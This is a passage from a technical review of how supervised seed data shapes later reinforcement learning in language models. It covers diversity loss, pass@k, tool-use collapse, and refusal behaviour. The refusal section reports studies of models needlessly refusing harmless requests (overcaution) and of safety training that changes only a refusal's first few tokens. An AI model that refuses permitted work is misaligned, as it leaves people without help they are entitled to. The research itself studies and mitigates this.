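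The researchers studied three lines of 7-billion-parameter models that share one base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RL. The RL-Zero line goes straight from the base model to RL. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers, removed any reasoning before the final answer, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives average changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

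| Line | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in the Think and Instruct lines came before RL. The Think seed data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which probably explains much of the large drop at SFT. The Instruct line starts its own SFT from the already narrowed Think SFT model, and training on answers from a wider range of sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of that gain, but it had less effect on the Think line, which had little variety left to lose.

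This is evidence that the breadth of the seed data affects narrowing, but it comes from comparing two lines of released models that also differ in their starting points and preference data. Both lines ended with similar amounts of variety, so broader seed data changed when variety was lost more than how much remained.

RL had a large effect on some tasks that the averages don't show. On GSM8K, it reduced the Instruct line's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the verifiable reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy. The result resembles the convergence in *Echo Chamber*, but in a model that had been through SFT on a mixture of sources. The measure records only how similar the answers are, not which format won or whether that format was already the most common.

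Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. The researchers compared variety among all answers with variety among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was between 57% and 64% on maths, 38% on one set of Python tasks and under 10% on another. RL-Zero's 93% therefore calls for some caution, because some of its models' variety consists of different mistakes. They answered only 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

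Measuring only variety of wording can also mislead. On short-story prompts, the Think line's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Variety of meaning fell most on tasks about contested values and common misconceptions, by 78% and 79%. Telling the Think models to answer without reasoning first did not restore variety, so the narrowing comes from what the models learned, not from the format of their output.

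### The dispute over pass@k

Many researchers instead judge narrowing by pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RL-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt per question, but that the base models caught up when both had many. They concluded that RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. Yuan and colleagues, however, found evidence that RL can teach new abilities. Their models could already apply two functions separately, and RL taught them to apply one to the output of the other.

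Qu argues that both findings can be right, because the result depends on what the model can do before RL. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL mainly makes them more frequent, which raises pass@1 more than pass@k at large k. If it knows the steps but almost never combines them, successful RL can raise both. Qu also warns that when there are few possible answers, lucky guesses can inflate pass@k at large k.

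Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that SFT causes the pattern Yue and colleagues saw. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints throughout. From each checkpoint they ran RL directly, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL on the same questions. On GSM8K, SFT raised pass@32 substantially, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Direct RL raised both. Even a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens went from about 2% to about 18% at pass@1.

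Their explanation is that SFT had already shown the model solutions to those questions, so RL refined them instead of finding others. However, SFT followed by RL and direct RL ended at similar pass@32 on checkpoints trained on at least 10 billion tokens. RL slightly lowered the high pass@32 that SFT had reached, while direct RL raised it from a lower level. The results therefore don't show that SFT leaves a model able to solve fewer questions. The base model also needed eight worked examples in its prompt to answer in a usable form, and the RL reward depended partly on format, so some of the gain from direct RL may have come from learning how to present an answer.

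Direct RL was less dependable in other respects. Some runs that started from early checkpoints did not improve at all, and the reported figures exclude them. On the harder MATH questions, direct RL did less well relative to SFT until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher but did not gain more from RL.

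The variety of the seed data also mattered. The default SFT used one solution per question. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per question, SFT alone gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than either direct RL or SFT followed by RL. Another recipe, which averaged an SFT update and an RL update at every step, had the highest pass@32 among methods limited to one solution per question, but a lower pass@1 than direct RL or SFT.

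Direct RL doesn't always widen a model's range. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues also skipped SFT, and pass@64 fell slightly in their main run. But their pre-training data contained millions of worked answers generated from GSM8K's training questions, so the models had already seen much of what SFT would have taught them. This fits Bansal and colleagues' explanation if prior exposure to solutions matters more than which training stage provided it.

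RL after SFT can also bring out rare solutions. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models on human games, then on synthetic reasoning examples, and finally with RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves that the seeded model already tended to play. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made a nearly absent correct move common, but it also reinforced wrong moves. These opposing effects may explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly in the larger models even as pass@1 rose.

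Pass@k can miss skew because it counts the questions a model can solve, whatever method or format it uses. A model that drops one of two formats keeps the same pass@k if the remaining format solves the same questions. Every Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues tested had a pass@16 between 94% and 97% on GSM8K, although the Think and Instruct lines had lost most of the variety in their answers.

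## Over-represented task shapes in tool use

A model that uses tools learns from whole trajectories, which alternate reasoning, tool calls and the tools' output until the model gives a final answer. The task shape of a trajectory is its structure, such as how many calls it contains or whether it sets out a plan before the first one. A seed set can over-represent a shape just as it can over-represent a format. Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on the effect of over-representing trajectories with many calls. Such trajectories led to the best model after RL in one experiment, but to a model that almost stopped using tools in the other.

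### Many calls in competition maths

Zhang, He and colleagues (*ASTER*, 2026) studied maths models that can run Python code while solving a problem. They wanted to prevent what they call interaction collapse, in which a model goes back to long reasoning in text during RL and runs code only for a trivial check at the end. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that already reasons at length, on three different seed sets, then gave each copy the same RL.

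The first set, ReTool, consists of text-only solutions in which code has replaced some of the calculations. The second, DemyAgent, contains about 3,000 complete tool-using solutions from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Most solutions in both sets have only one or two tool calls, and fewer than 2% have more than ten. The researchers built the third set themselves. GPT-OSS-20B wrote its 45,000 solutions, and the researchers kept only those with a correct answer and no failed calls.

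The model seeded with ReTool made more tool calls early in RL, then dropped to a low level, and its accuracy soon stopped improving. The model seeded with DemyAgent settled at about four calls per attempt. Neither did better than a model trained with RL and no seed data. The model seeded with the third set kept using code heavily and was the most accurate. Changing the reward did not have the same effect as changing the seed data. When an unseeded model earned a reward only for right answers that used code, it used more code at first but often fell back to shallow checks.

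These sets differ in size, style and source as well as in shape. A second experiment isolates shape better because it groups the 45,000 solutions by number of calls.

| Seed set | Trajectories | Rank on AIME 2025 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| At least nine calls | 4,000 | 1 |
| All | 45,000 | 2 |
| At most five calls | 37,000 | 3 |
| At most one call | 22,000 | 4 |

The sets still differ in size, but size can't explain their ranking. Adding longer trajectories to the one-call set improved the result, and removing the short ones improved it again, even though this left less than a tenth of the data. However, with the six passes in the researchers' standard setup, supervised training on the smallest set takes about 190 updates, compared with about 2,100 for the full set. Long SFT can reduce what a model explores during RL, so the smallest set's lead over the full set may come partly from its shorter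 SFT.

The full set was also skewed towards short trajectories. About half had at most one tool call, and only about 9% had nine or more. The model seeded with it still kept using tools heavily, so a majority of short examples does not by itself cause tool use to collapse. Long trajectories may only need to be common enough for the model to sample them.

Training on the set with at least nine calls lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 72.7% to 54.6%, but RL then raised it to 85.0%. This is another case where the SFT score was a poor predictor of the score after RL. The number of calls per attempt fell during the first stage of RL and rose again in the second, when the researchers allowed longer answers and removed questions the model always got right.

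The limit on calls during RL also affected scores. One model could make up to 50 calls per attempt and another only 10. With 256 calls allowed at test time, the first scored 83.0% and the second 77.7%. With only two allowed, the first scored 32.3% and the second 51.5%. A habit of making many calls therefore lowers scores when the model can make only a few.

### Many calls in questions about images

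Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they compared three seed sets using Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. The model had one tool for enlarging part of an image and another for running Python. Each seed set contained 2,000 trajectories and roughly the same total number of tokens. In every set, 750 trajectories used the zoom tool, 750 used code and the same 500 used no tool. The sets were meant to differ only in the number of calls in the tool-using trajectories. RL then rewarded only the final answer.

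The last column of the table gives accuracy with tools available minus accuracy with them switched off, in percentage points. Each arrow points from the value before RL to the value after it.

| Calls per tool-using seed example | Accuracy after RL | Attempts that used a tool | Calls per tool-using attempt | Effect of having tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% | 68% → 75% | 1.2 → 1.3 | −0.3 → 0.0 |
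| Two or three | 67.7% | 59% → 21% | 4.0 → 3.0 | −14.7 → −2.9 |
| Four or more | 66.2% | 51% → 5% | 5.6 → 6.3 | −20.1 → −2.7 |

The last column largely explains the third. In the two sets with more calls, tools made the seeded model much less accurate, and RL reduced tool use, as the selection equation predicts. In the one-call set, tools made almost no difference to accuracy, and tool use drifted slightly upwards.

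For the model seeded with many calls, less frequent tool use is enough to explain the whole reduction in the penalty after RL. Before RL, it lost 20 points while using tools on half the questions, or about 40 points per tool-using attempt. Afterwards, it lost 2.7 points while using them on 5% of questions, or about 49 points per tool-using attempt, so the smaller penalty doesn't mean it had learned to use tools well. For the model seeded with two or three calls, the loss per tool-using attempt fell from about 25 points to 14, so its remaining calls probably did become less harmful. These figures are rough because the models may have used tools on different questions after RL, and describing the tools in the prompt can affect answers even when a model doesn't call them.

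Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, developed a more careful version of this accounting. They tested each checkpoint with and without a zoom tool and split the difference into gains and harms. The gain from calls is the product of three quantities:

- the share of questions the model gets wrong without the tool
- how often it calls the tool on those questions
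- how often it is then right

The harm from calls has the same form, but it starts from the questions the model gets right without the tool and counts how often the model gets them wrong after a call. Two more terms cover answers that change even though the model doesn't call the tool.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without the tool and calls it on half of all questions. If calling the tool corrects 20% of the answers that would have been wrong, it adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 points, to accuracy. If it also changes 15% of the answers that would have been right to wrong ones, it subtracts 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 4.5 points. RL could reduce the net loss from 0.5 points to 0.1 just by making the model call the tool on only one question in ten, even if the model got no better at using it.

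Ma and colleagues found something similar in two models, one of which was the model Hu and colleagues used. Most of the improvement during RL also appeared when the tool was unavailable. RL reduced the harm from having the tool, but it did little to help the models use the tool to fix answers they would otherwise get wrong. Ma and colleagues tested only zooming, so the result may not apply to code.

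### How the two results fit together

Hu and colleagues held the number of tokens roughly constant, so trajectories with more calls had less room for reasoning before each one. The average was 623 tokens per call in the one-call set, 302 in the middle set and 161 in the set with four or more calls. For code, the average fell from 991 to 134. The set with four or more calls therefore over-represents one kind of long trajectory, with many calls and little reasoning before each.

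In *ASTER*, the teacher model reasoned at its high setting and a trajectory could run to 32,000 tokens, whereas trajectories in Hu and colleagues' third set averaged 931 tokens of reasoning, calls and answers. Zhang, He and colleagues do not report how much reasoning came before each call, so it is plausible but unproven that their model trained on better-prepared calls. Hu and colleagues also regard the two results as complementary for this reason.

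The models and tasks differed as well. Qwen3-4B-Thinking already reasoned at length, and exact calculation is often useful in competition maths. The image model was about as accurate without tools as with them, even after one-call seeding, so RL had little gain in accuracy to reinforce. It was also limited to eight calls in both RL and the tests. After seeding with the many-call set, it averaged between five and six calls, so some attempts may have run out of calls or tokens before reaching an answer.

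The RL run in the image experiment was also much shorter, at 32 updates. In *ASTER*, a single pass through the 17,000 training questions took about 266 updates, and training continued for several passes. Hu and colleagues used more attempts per update, but that makes up only part of the difference. Longer training did not help their third model, though. Its tool use fell to 0.12% when they doubled the run to 64 updates.

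Yu and colleagues also found that fewer, more deliberate tool calls often gave better results than frequent ones. However, their reward included a bonus of 0.1 per call, up to a limit, so the number of calls in their runs reflects the bonus as well as whether the calls helped. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared training on single-turn and multi-turn examples under the same data budget. The multi-turn examples lowered scores on multi-turn tests of tool calling, while the single-turn examples left those scores largely unchanged. The paper suggests that the quality of multi-turn trajectories and their fit to the task may matter more than including them at all.

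### Selecting for reasoning before each call

If short reasoning was the problem, choosing trajectories with more reasoning should help. Hu and colleagues ranked the tool-using trajectories in their third set by the average number of reasoning tokens before each call and kept the highest-ranked ones, along with some tool-free examples. The filtered set had 320 trajectories and about a quarter of the original tokens. The researchers trained on it for four passes instead of one, so the total amount of supervised training stayed about the same.

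The filter raised the average number of reasoning tokens per call from 161 to 263 but barely changed the number of calls per tool-using trajectory, which went from 5.0 to 4.8. After the same RL, accuracy was 69.8% with the filtered set and 66.2% with the unfiltered set. Several controls help separate the possible causes.

| Seed data, all from the set with four or more calls | Accuracy after RL |
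|---|---|
| All 2,000 trajectories | 66.2% |
| Random quarter, four passes | 66.7% |
| Random quarter matched on source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.4% |
| Quarter with the most reasoning per call | 69.8% |
| Quarter with the most reasoning in total | 65.2% |

Repeating a smaller set accounts for about 0.4 points of the 3.5-point gain, and the mix of sources, tools and lengths accounts for another 1.7. That leaves 1.4 points for reasoning before each call. Selecting by total reasoning did not help, probably because a trajectory with many calls can have a high total even if there is little reasoning before each one.

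The 1.4-point difference is the weakest part of the evidence because it comes from single runs. Hu and colleagues repeated the unfiltered and filtered versions with three random seeds each. Filtering improved accuracy by 2.1 points on average, and accuracy with the unfiltered set had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. They did not repeat the controls, so chance could account for some of the differences between the controls. Filtering also improved a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 1.7 points.

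In a further test, the researchers used a larger filtered set and kept the questions, calls and answers fixed, but cut about half the text before each call, leaving the earliest sentences and the last one. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%, even with twice as many passes to make up for the lost tokens. This is more direct evidence that the reasoning matters, although the deletions may also have lowered accuracy by making the text disjointed.

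Without tools, the filtered and unfiltered models scored about the same, at 68.6% and 68.9%. Turning tools on raised the filtered model's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the unfiltered model's by 2.7. The filter therefore seems to have improved the model's tool calls more than its general ability to read images.

The filter did not prevent tool use from falling. In the longer training run, the filtered model used tools on 58% of questions at the start, 3% after 16 updates, 5% after 32 and 19% after 64. At update 16, the unfiltered model was still using tools on 6% of questions, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the filter had made the collapse worse.

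### Frequency and internal form

A task shape's frequency is how often the model uses it, and its internal form is what happens within it, such as how much the model reasons before a call, how it fills in the call and what it does with the result. In Hu and colleagues' main runs, RL changed the frequency of tool use by up to 45 percentage points, but among attempts that still used tools, the ranking of the three models by number of calls stayed the same.

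One likely reason is that every seed set included tool-free examples, so the model sampled attempts with and without tools, and reward could favour the better option. But a model whose tool-using examples all contain at least four calls will seldom try a single well-prepared call, so RL can seldom reward one. Using tools less often also gives the model less practice with them. If only 5% of attempts use a tool, the model can learn how to use one from only about 130 of the 2,560 attempts in each update.

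Differences in call quality also persisted. Hu and colleagues used the language model GPT-6.1-Sol to judge samples from the unfiltered and filtered models on two sets of maths questions with images. The table shows how often each model correctly used the result when its code ran successfully.

| Test | Unfiltered, before → after RL | Filtered, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 8% → 42% | 16% → 71% |
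| WeMath | 64% → 59% | 72% → 84% |

The filtered model was better before RL, and its lead grew during RL. But the large rise on MathVista in both models shows that internal form is not fixed. The difference between the models persisted, but this comparison is imperfect because the judge saw attempts at different questions from each model.

Some parts of the internal form changed a lot during RL. In the unfiltered model, reasoning before the first call grew from 266 to 385 tokens, close to the filtered model's final 377. The seed trajectories probably varied enough in the length of this reasoning for RL to favour the longer versions. Reasoning before the second and third calls grew much less.

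The number of calls can also change. The model seeded with DemyAgent reached about four calls per attempt, although most of its seed examples had one or two. An extra call repeats a step the model can already perform, so sampling may produce it more easily than a different way of preparing the call. However, Zhang, He and colleagues report that tool use during RL stayed close to the pattern of the seed data when they varied the number of calls.

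### Identical trajectories, different training

*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of running SFT on the same 50,000 seed trajectories, which show a model typing commands into a computer terminal and reading the output. One version computed the loss only on the model's own reasoning and commands, as SFT normally does. The other also trained the model to predict the terminal's output. Counting task shapes would miss this difference because the trajectories were identical. Both versions then went through 135 steps of the same RL.

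| Model and test | Standard SFT, before → after RL | SFT with output, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, terminal tasks, pass@1 | 4.5% → 5.6% | 4.4% → 7.2% |
| 4B, code editing, pass@1 | 1.4% → 9.7% | 1.0% → 13.9% |
| 8B, terminal tasks, pass@1 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 7.9% → 11.0% |
| 8B, terminal tasks, pass@16 | 24.7% → 23.6% | 22.5% → 27.0% |

On terminal tasks, the two 4-billion-parameter models had nearly equal scores before RL and clearly different scores after it. At 8 billion parameters, predicting the output made the model less reliable on a single attempt but let it solve more tasks within 16 attempts (24 of 89, against 21 without prediction). The reported uncertainty of about 1.3 points on each of those two scores covers repeated attempts by the same model but not repeated training runs.

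After RL, both models were about equally certain how a command should begin, but the one trained on terminal output varied the later parts more, such as arguments and file paths. Making the standard model's sampling more random did not close the gap, so the variety had to be in useful places. Standard SFT had also left the model worse at predicting the terminal's output than it was before any fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that learning what a command does preserves sensible alternatives for RL to try. As support, pairing commands with output from unrelated trajectories cut the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@1 after SFT from 7.9% to 3.7%.

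### Seed data from a mismatched teacher

The internal form of seed data also depends on which model writes it. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to break a question into ordered sub-questions before searching for documents. They first taught this to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model through two stages of RL, then used 4,500 of its successful trajectories to seed other models. For comparison, they seeded the same models with 4,500 correct trajectories from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

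After RL, the small model's data gave better average accuracy for all three models tested.

| Model trained | Seed data from the 72B model | Seed data from the 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8% | 45.3% |

Training stability differed more than accuracy. RL remained stable with the small model's data, but with the larger model's data it collapsed in multiple runs for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives their best scores before the collapse. Qian and colleagues argue that the larger model reasons and structures its output in ways the smaller models can't reliably reproduce, so SFT leaves them poorly prepared to learn from their own attempts.

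That explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The small teacher had already trained on the reward later used to train the other models with RL, so its trajectories may have suited that reward better. The researchers also balanced its data by number of searches, with 20% of trajectories using one search, 50% two, 20% three and 10% four or more. They describe the larger model's data only as filtered for correctness, so the two sets may have differed in their mix of shapes as well as their source.

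Their attempts to teach planning without seed data also show that a model can write a plan without following it. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote answers in the required format, with a plan followed by reasoning and searches, but its reasoning was generic and ignored the sub-questions it had just written. The policy entropy was very low from the start, so RL had few attempts to reward in which the reasoning followed the plan more closely. A developer who only counted plans would have missed this problem, because plans were already frequent.

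## Refusal rates and refusal styles

A seed set can skew how often a model refuses, which requests it refuses and how it words the refusal. Suppose a seed set contains 50 refusals, which all respond to requests for help with crimes and all begin "I'm sorry, but I can't". The trained model might refuse too often, refuse to explain how to kill a Python process because the question contains the word "kill", or apologise in the same words every time.

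RL can correct a skewed refusal rate or refusal style only if the skew affects the score. On a harmless request, a refusal and a good answer are equally safe, so a reward for safety alone doesn't favour the answer. The same reward favours refusing harmful requests, and because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, this can also make it refuse more often when it doesn't need to. Adding helpfulness to the reward penalises needless refusals, but two refusals of the same harmful request can still earn the same score even if their styles differ.

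| What the reward scores | Needless refusal of a harmless request | Wording of a justified refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No penalty | No deliberate effect |
| Safety and helpfulness | Penalty, if RL includes such requests | No deliberate effect |
| Safety, helpfulness and a named style | Penalty, if RL includes such requests | Direct effect |

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

The share of refusals in the seed data does not reliably predict how often a model will refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, notes that a share of about 5% is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. SFT trains the model to match the frequencies in each context, so even a few examples can teach it to refuse harmful requests if every such request in the seed set gets a refusal.

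But harmful requests also contain harmless words, and the model can learn to refuse any request that contains them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training prompts while keeping the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 8B without safety training refused 4% of these harmless prompts. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the loss weighted refusals at 0.2 and ordinary helpful answers at 0.8, it still refused 71%.

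The choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number. The model refused 96% of the school maths questions in GSM8K when it was trained on refusals and about 22,000 general instructions, but 1% when the refusals were instead combined with 248 harmless prompts built from the harmful ones. With the 248 prompts, it still refused 59% of a harder set of harmless requests that look suspicious, and the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse on one benchmark rose from 1% to 8%. *STAR-1* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in reasoning models. Adding harmless examples to 1,000 safety examples raised the models' answer rate on borderline harmless requests from 69% to 78%, but their safety score fell from 94% to 90%.

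Wording can also affect which requests trigger a refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the structure of the safety answers. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Safety answers in the seed data | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
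|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |

The safety prompts were the same in every row, so the differences must come from the wording of the answers. Kim and Kim argue that a stock refusal leads the model to rely on superficial cues in the prompt. The model also answered more harmless prompts when the reasons given in the refusals named the requested action (80%) than when they were generic (66%). A developer whose model refuses the wrong requests may therefore need to change how the seed refusals are written as well as which prompts they answer. The experiment used only SFT and didn't test whether RL would remove the effect.

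### Why a stock opening persists

Finished models can begin nearly all their answers to harmful requests with stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

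The opening words of a refusal largely determine the rest of the answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the test instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its answers start with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore achieve much of its effect by changing only the opening. They also found that the KL divergence between the safety-trained models and their base versions was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

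*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern through the size of the training updates. In SFT, the update to the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.98 if "sorry" starts at 2%, but only 0.1 for a later word in the refusal that already has a probability of 90%. A base model can continue a refusal fairly well once it has begun, so most of the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

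Their proof assumes that later tokens are nearly certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but reached only about 0.5, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in the proof. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that RL from human feedback and DPO also concentrate their updates on early tokens, partly because these tokens influence every later prediction.

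In RL, the stock opening also limits what the model samples. If each attempt had a 4% chance of opening differently, 28% of groups of eight would contain at least one such attempt, but the 96% figures are shares across prompts, so alternatives may be much rarer on many individual prompts. For RL to favor an alternative, it must also earn a higher reward when it appears. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", the model will seldom give the safe part of the requested information, so there will be few partial answers for RL to reward.

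More recent work suggests that this concentration is common but avoidable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as changing little beyond the first few tokens. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that staged preference training affected later tokens much more than standard DPO did. A measure of how strongly a model avoids unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. Even with deeper safety training, though, the refusals themselves may be just as uniform.

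### Rewards that name the style

OpenAI tested a direct remedy in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, defined the ideal answer to most harmful requests as a short apology and a statement that the model can't help, with no judgmental language and nothing added. A grader model estimated the probability that each of several simple statements was true of an answer, such as "contains a short apology". RL then used the reward

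total reward = score from the reward model + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where φᵢ is mostly the probability that statement i is true and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal answers scored higher than flawed or unsafe ones. The table shows how often their medium-sized model refused in the ideal style when it should refuse.

| Safety examples in the seed data | Reward in RL | Ideal style before RL | Ideal style after RL |
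|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusals | Helpfulness | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Ideal refusals | Helpfulness and rules | 56.2% | 76.7% |
| None | Helpfulness and rules | 0.0% | 61.7% |
| Outdated safety data | Helpfulness and outdated safety preferences | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Outdated safety data | The same, plus rules | 6.7% | 75.2% |

The seeded style disappeared when the reward covered only helpfulness. This can be consistent with stock openings persisting, because an answer had to meet every condition to count as ideal. One helpfulness-only model still opened a refusal with "I apologize, but I cannot", but then moralised. RL also had plenty of alternatives to reinforce, because almost half of the seeded model's answers were not in the ideal style.

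The unseeded model's rate of ideal refusals probably rose from 0.0% to 61.7% because the rules gave partial credit, for example for a short apology in an otherwise flawed refusal. The model may also have produced a few ideal refusals from the start, since a measured rate of 0.0% on a few hundred prompts doesn't rule them out. Seeding still raised the final rate by 15 points, and the seeded model refused fewer harmless requests.

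The rules also needed enough weight. Multiplying one set of hand-chosen weights by ten raised the share of refusals that were ideal after RL from 2.9% to 67.5%. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the evaluation used the same kind of statements and grader as the training. The largest grader agreed with human labels 94% of the time.

Mu and colleagues also saw a reward model skew the refusal rate. Their first model trained with human safety preferences refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the preference data on harmless requests included a refusal marked as bad, so examples of good refusals outnumbered examples of bad ones by three to one. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, yet this imbalance led the reward model to score needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers.

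The researchers then added a low-ranked refusal to the data for every harmless request. In a human evaluation of the largest models, the model trained on the corrected data refused 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the model trained with rules. The model trained on the corrected data never produced unsafe content, while the rule-trained model did in about 3% of cases.

### From refusals to safe completions

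By 2025, OpenAI wanted a different style. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training a model to give as much help as its safety policy allows. A short refusal with nothing added, which had been the ideal, now counted as a poor answer in many situations, so a seed set full of such refusals would have become skewed without any change to the data.

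The older approach also made refusals depend heavily on phrasing. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

The new reward for safety-related prompts is r = h × s, where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, both from 0 to 1. For example, a full answer to a risky request with h = 1 and s = 0 would get a reward of 0, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would get 0.1, and a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, would get 0.6. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and offering alternatives, so the reward also distinguishes between styles of refusal.

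Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise matched models similar to o4-mini, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The new method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and safety was similar on the rest. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so part of the gain reflects the change in style.

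Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. A comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3 showed a similar pattern, but those two models differ in many other ways.

These results do not isolate the effect of RL, because the seed data changed too. The new SFT examples taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. The model probably sampled partial answers from the start of RL, which would have made them much easier to reinforce.

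### Which refusals the reward tests

A comparison can favour RL over SFT without showing that RL corrected a skew. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained reasoning models on the STAR-1 prompts with either SFT or RL, so RL replaced SFT rather than following it. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 26% before training, 59% after SFT and 66% after RL. Qwen3-8B scored 40%, 51% and 58%. On AttaQ, which scores how harmless the answers are, the distilled model's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 with SFT and 0.78 with RL.

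Neither test covers needless refusals. The training set contains only harmful requests, so RL could not penalise refusals of harmless ones. The models may have become better at recognising harm or more likely to refuse in general. *STAR-1* reports that SFT on the same data caused some needless refusals.

Jia and colleagues also measured the distilled model's entropy, or uncertainty, at words such as "wait" and "but", where its reasoning might change direction. On harmful prompts, entropy fell from 0.24 bits to 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On competition maths, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after RL. RL therefore narrowed the model's reasoning mainly on the kind of prompt used in RL training. Any later training would then have fewer alternative responses to harmful requests to reinforce.

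In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (June 2026), Guo, Xu and Ritter trained a small monitor that watches a conversation and tells an assistant model how to respond. The monitor can do nothing or choose from eleven interventions, such as asking about the user's purpose, steering towards a safer goal or telling the assistant to refuse. The study included harmless conversations and directly penalised needless interventions. Simulated conversations contained too few examples of the rarer interventions, so the researchers replaced each intervention in the seed data with one drawn at random from the eleven, but left decisions to do nothing unchanged.

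This balanced the types of intervention without changing how often the monitor intervened. It also paired many situations in the seed data with unsuitable actions, much as Krishnamurthy and colleagues' mixed seed set paired problems with unsuitable methods. The monitor needed RL to learn which intervention suited which situation.

Half the reward depended on whether the conversation stayed safe and half on how often the monitor intervened. In a harmless conversation of five turns, a single intervention cut the intervention half from 0.5 to 0.12. In a malicious conversation, the monitor received the full 0.5 for intervening once or twice and 0 for never intervening. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant.

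| | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with an intervention, harmless conversations | 22.6% | 5.4% |
| Turns with an intervention, malicious conversations | 70.5% | 40.4% |
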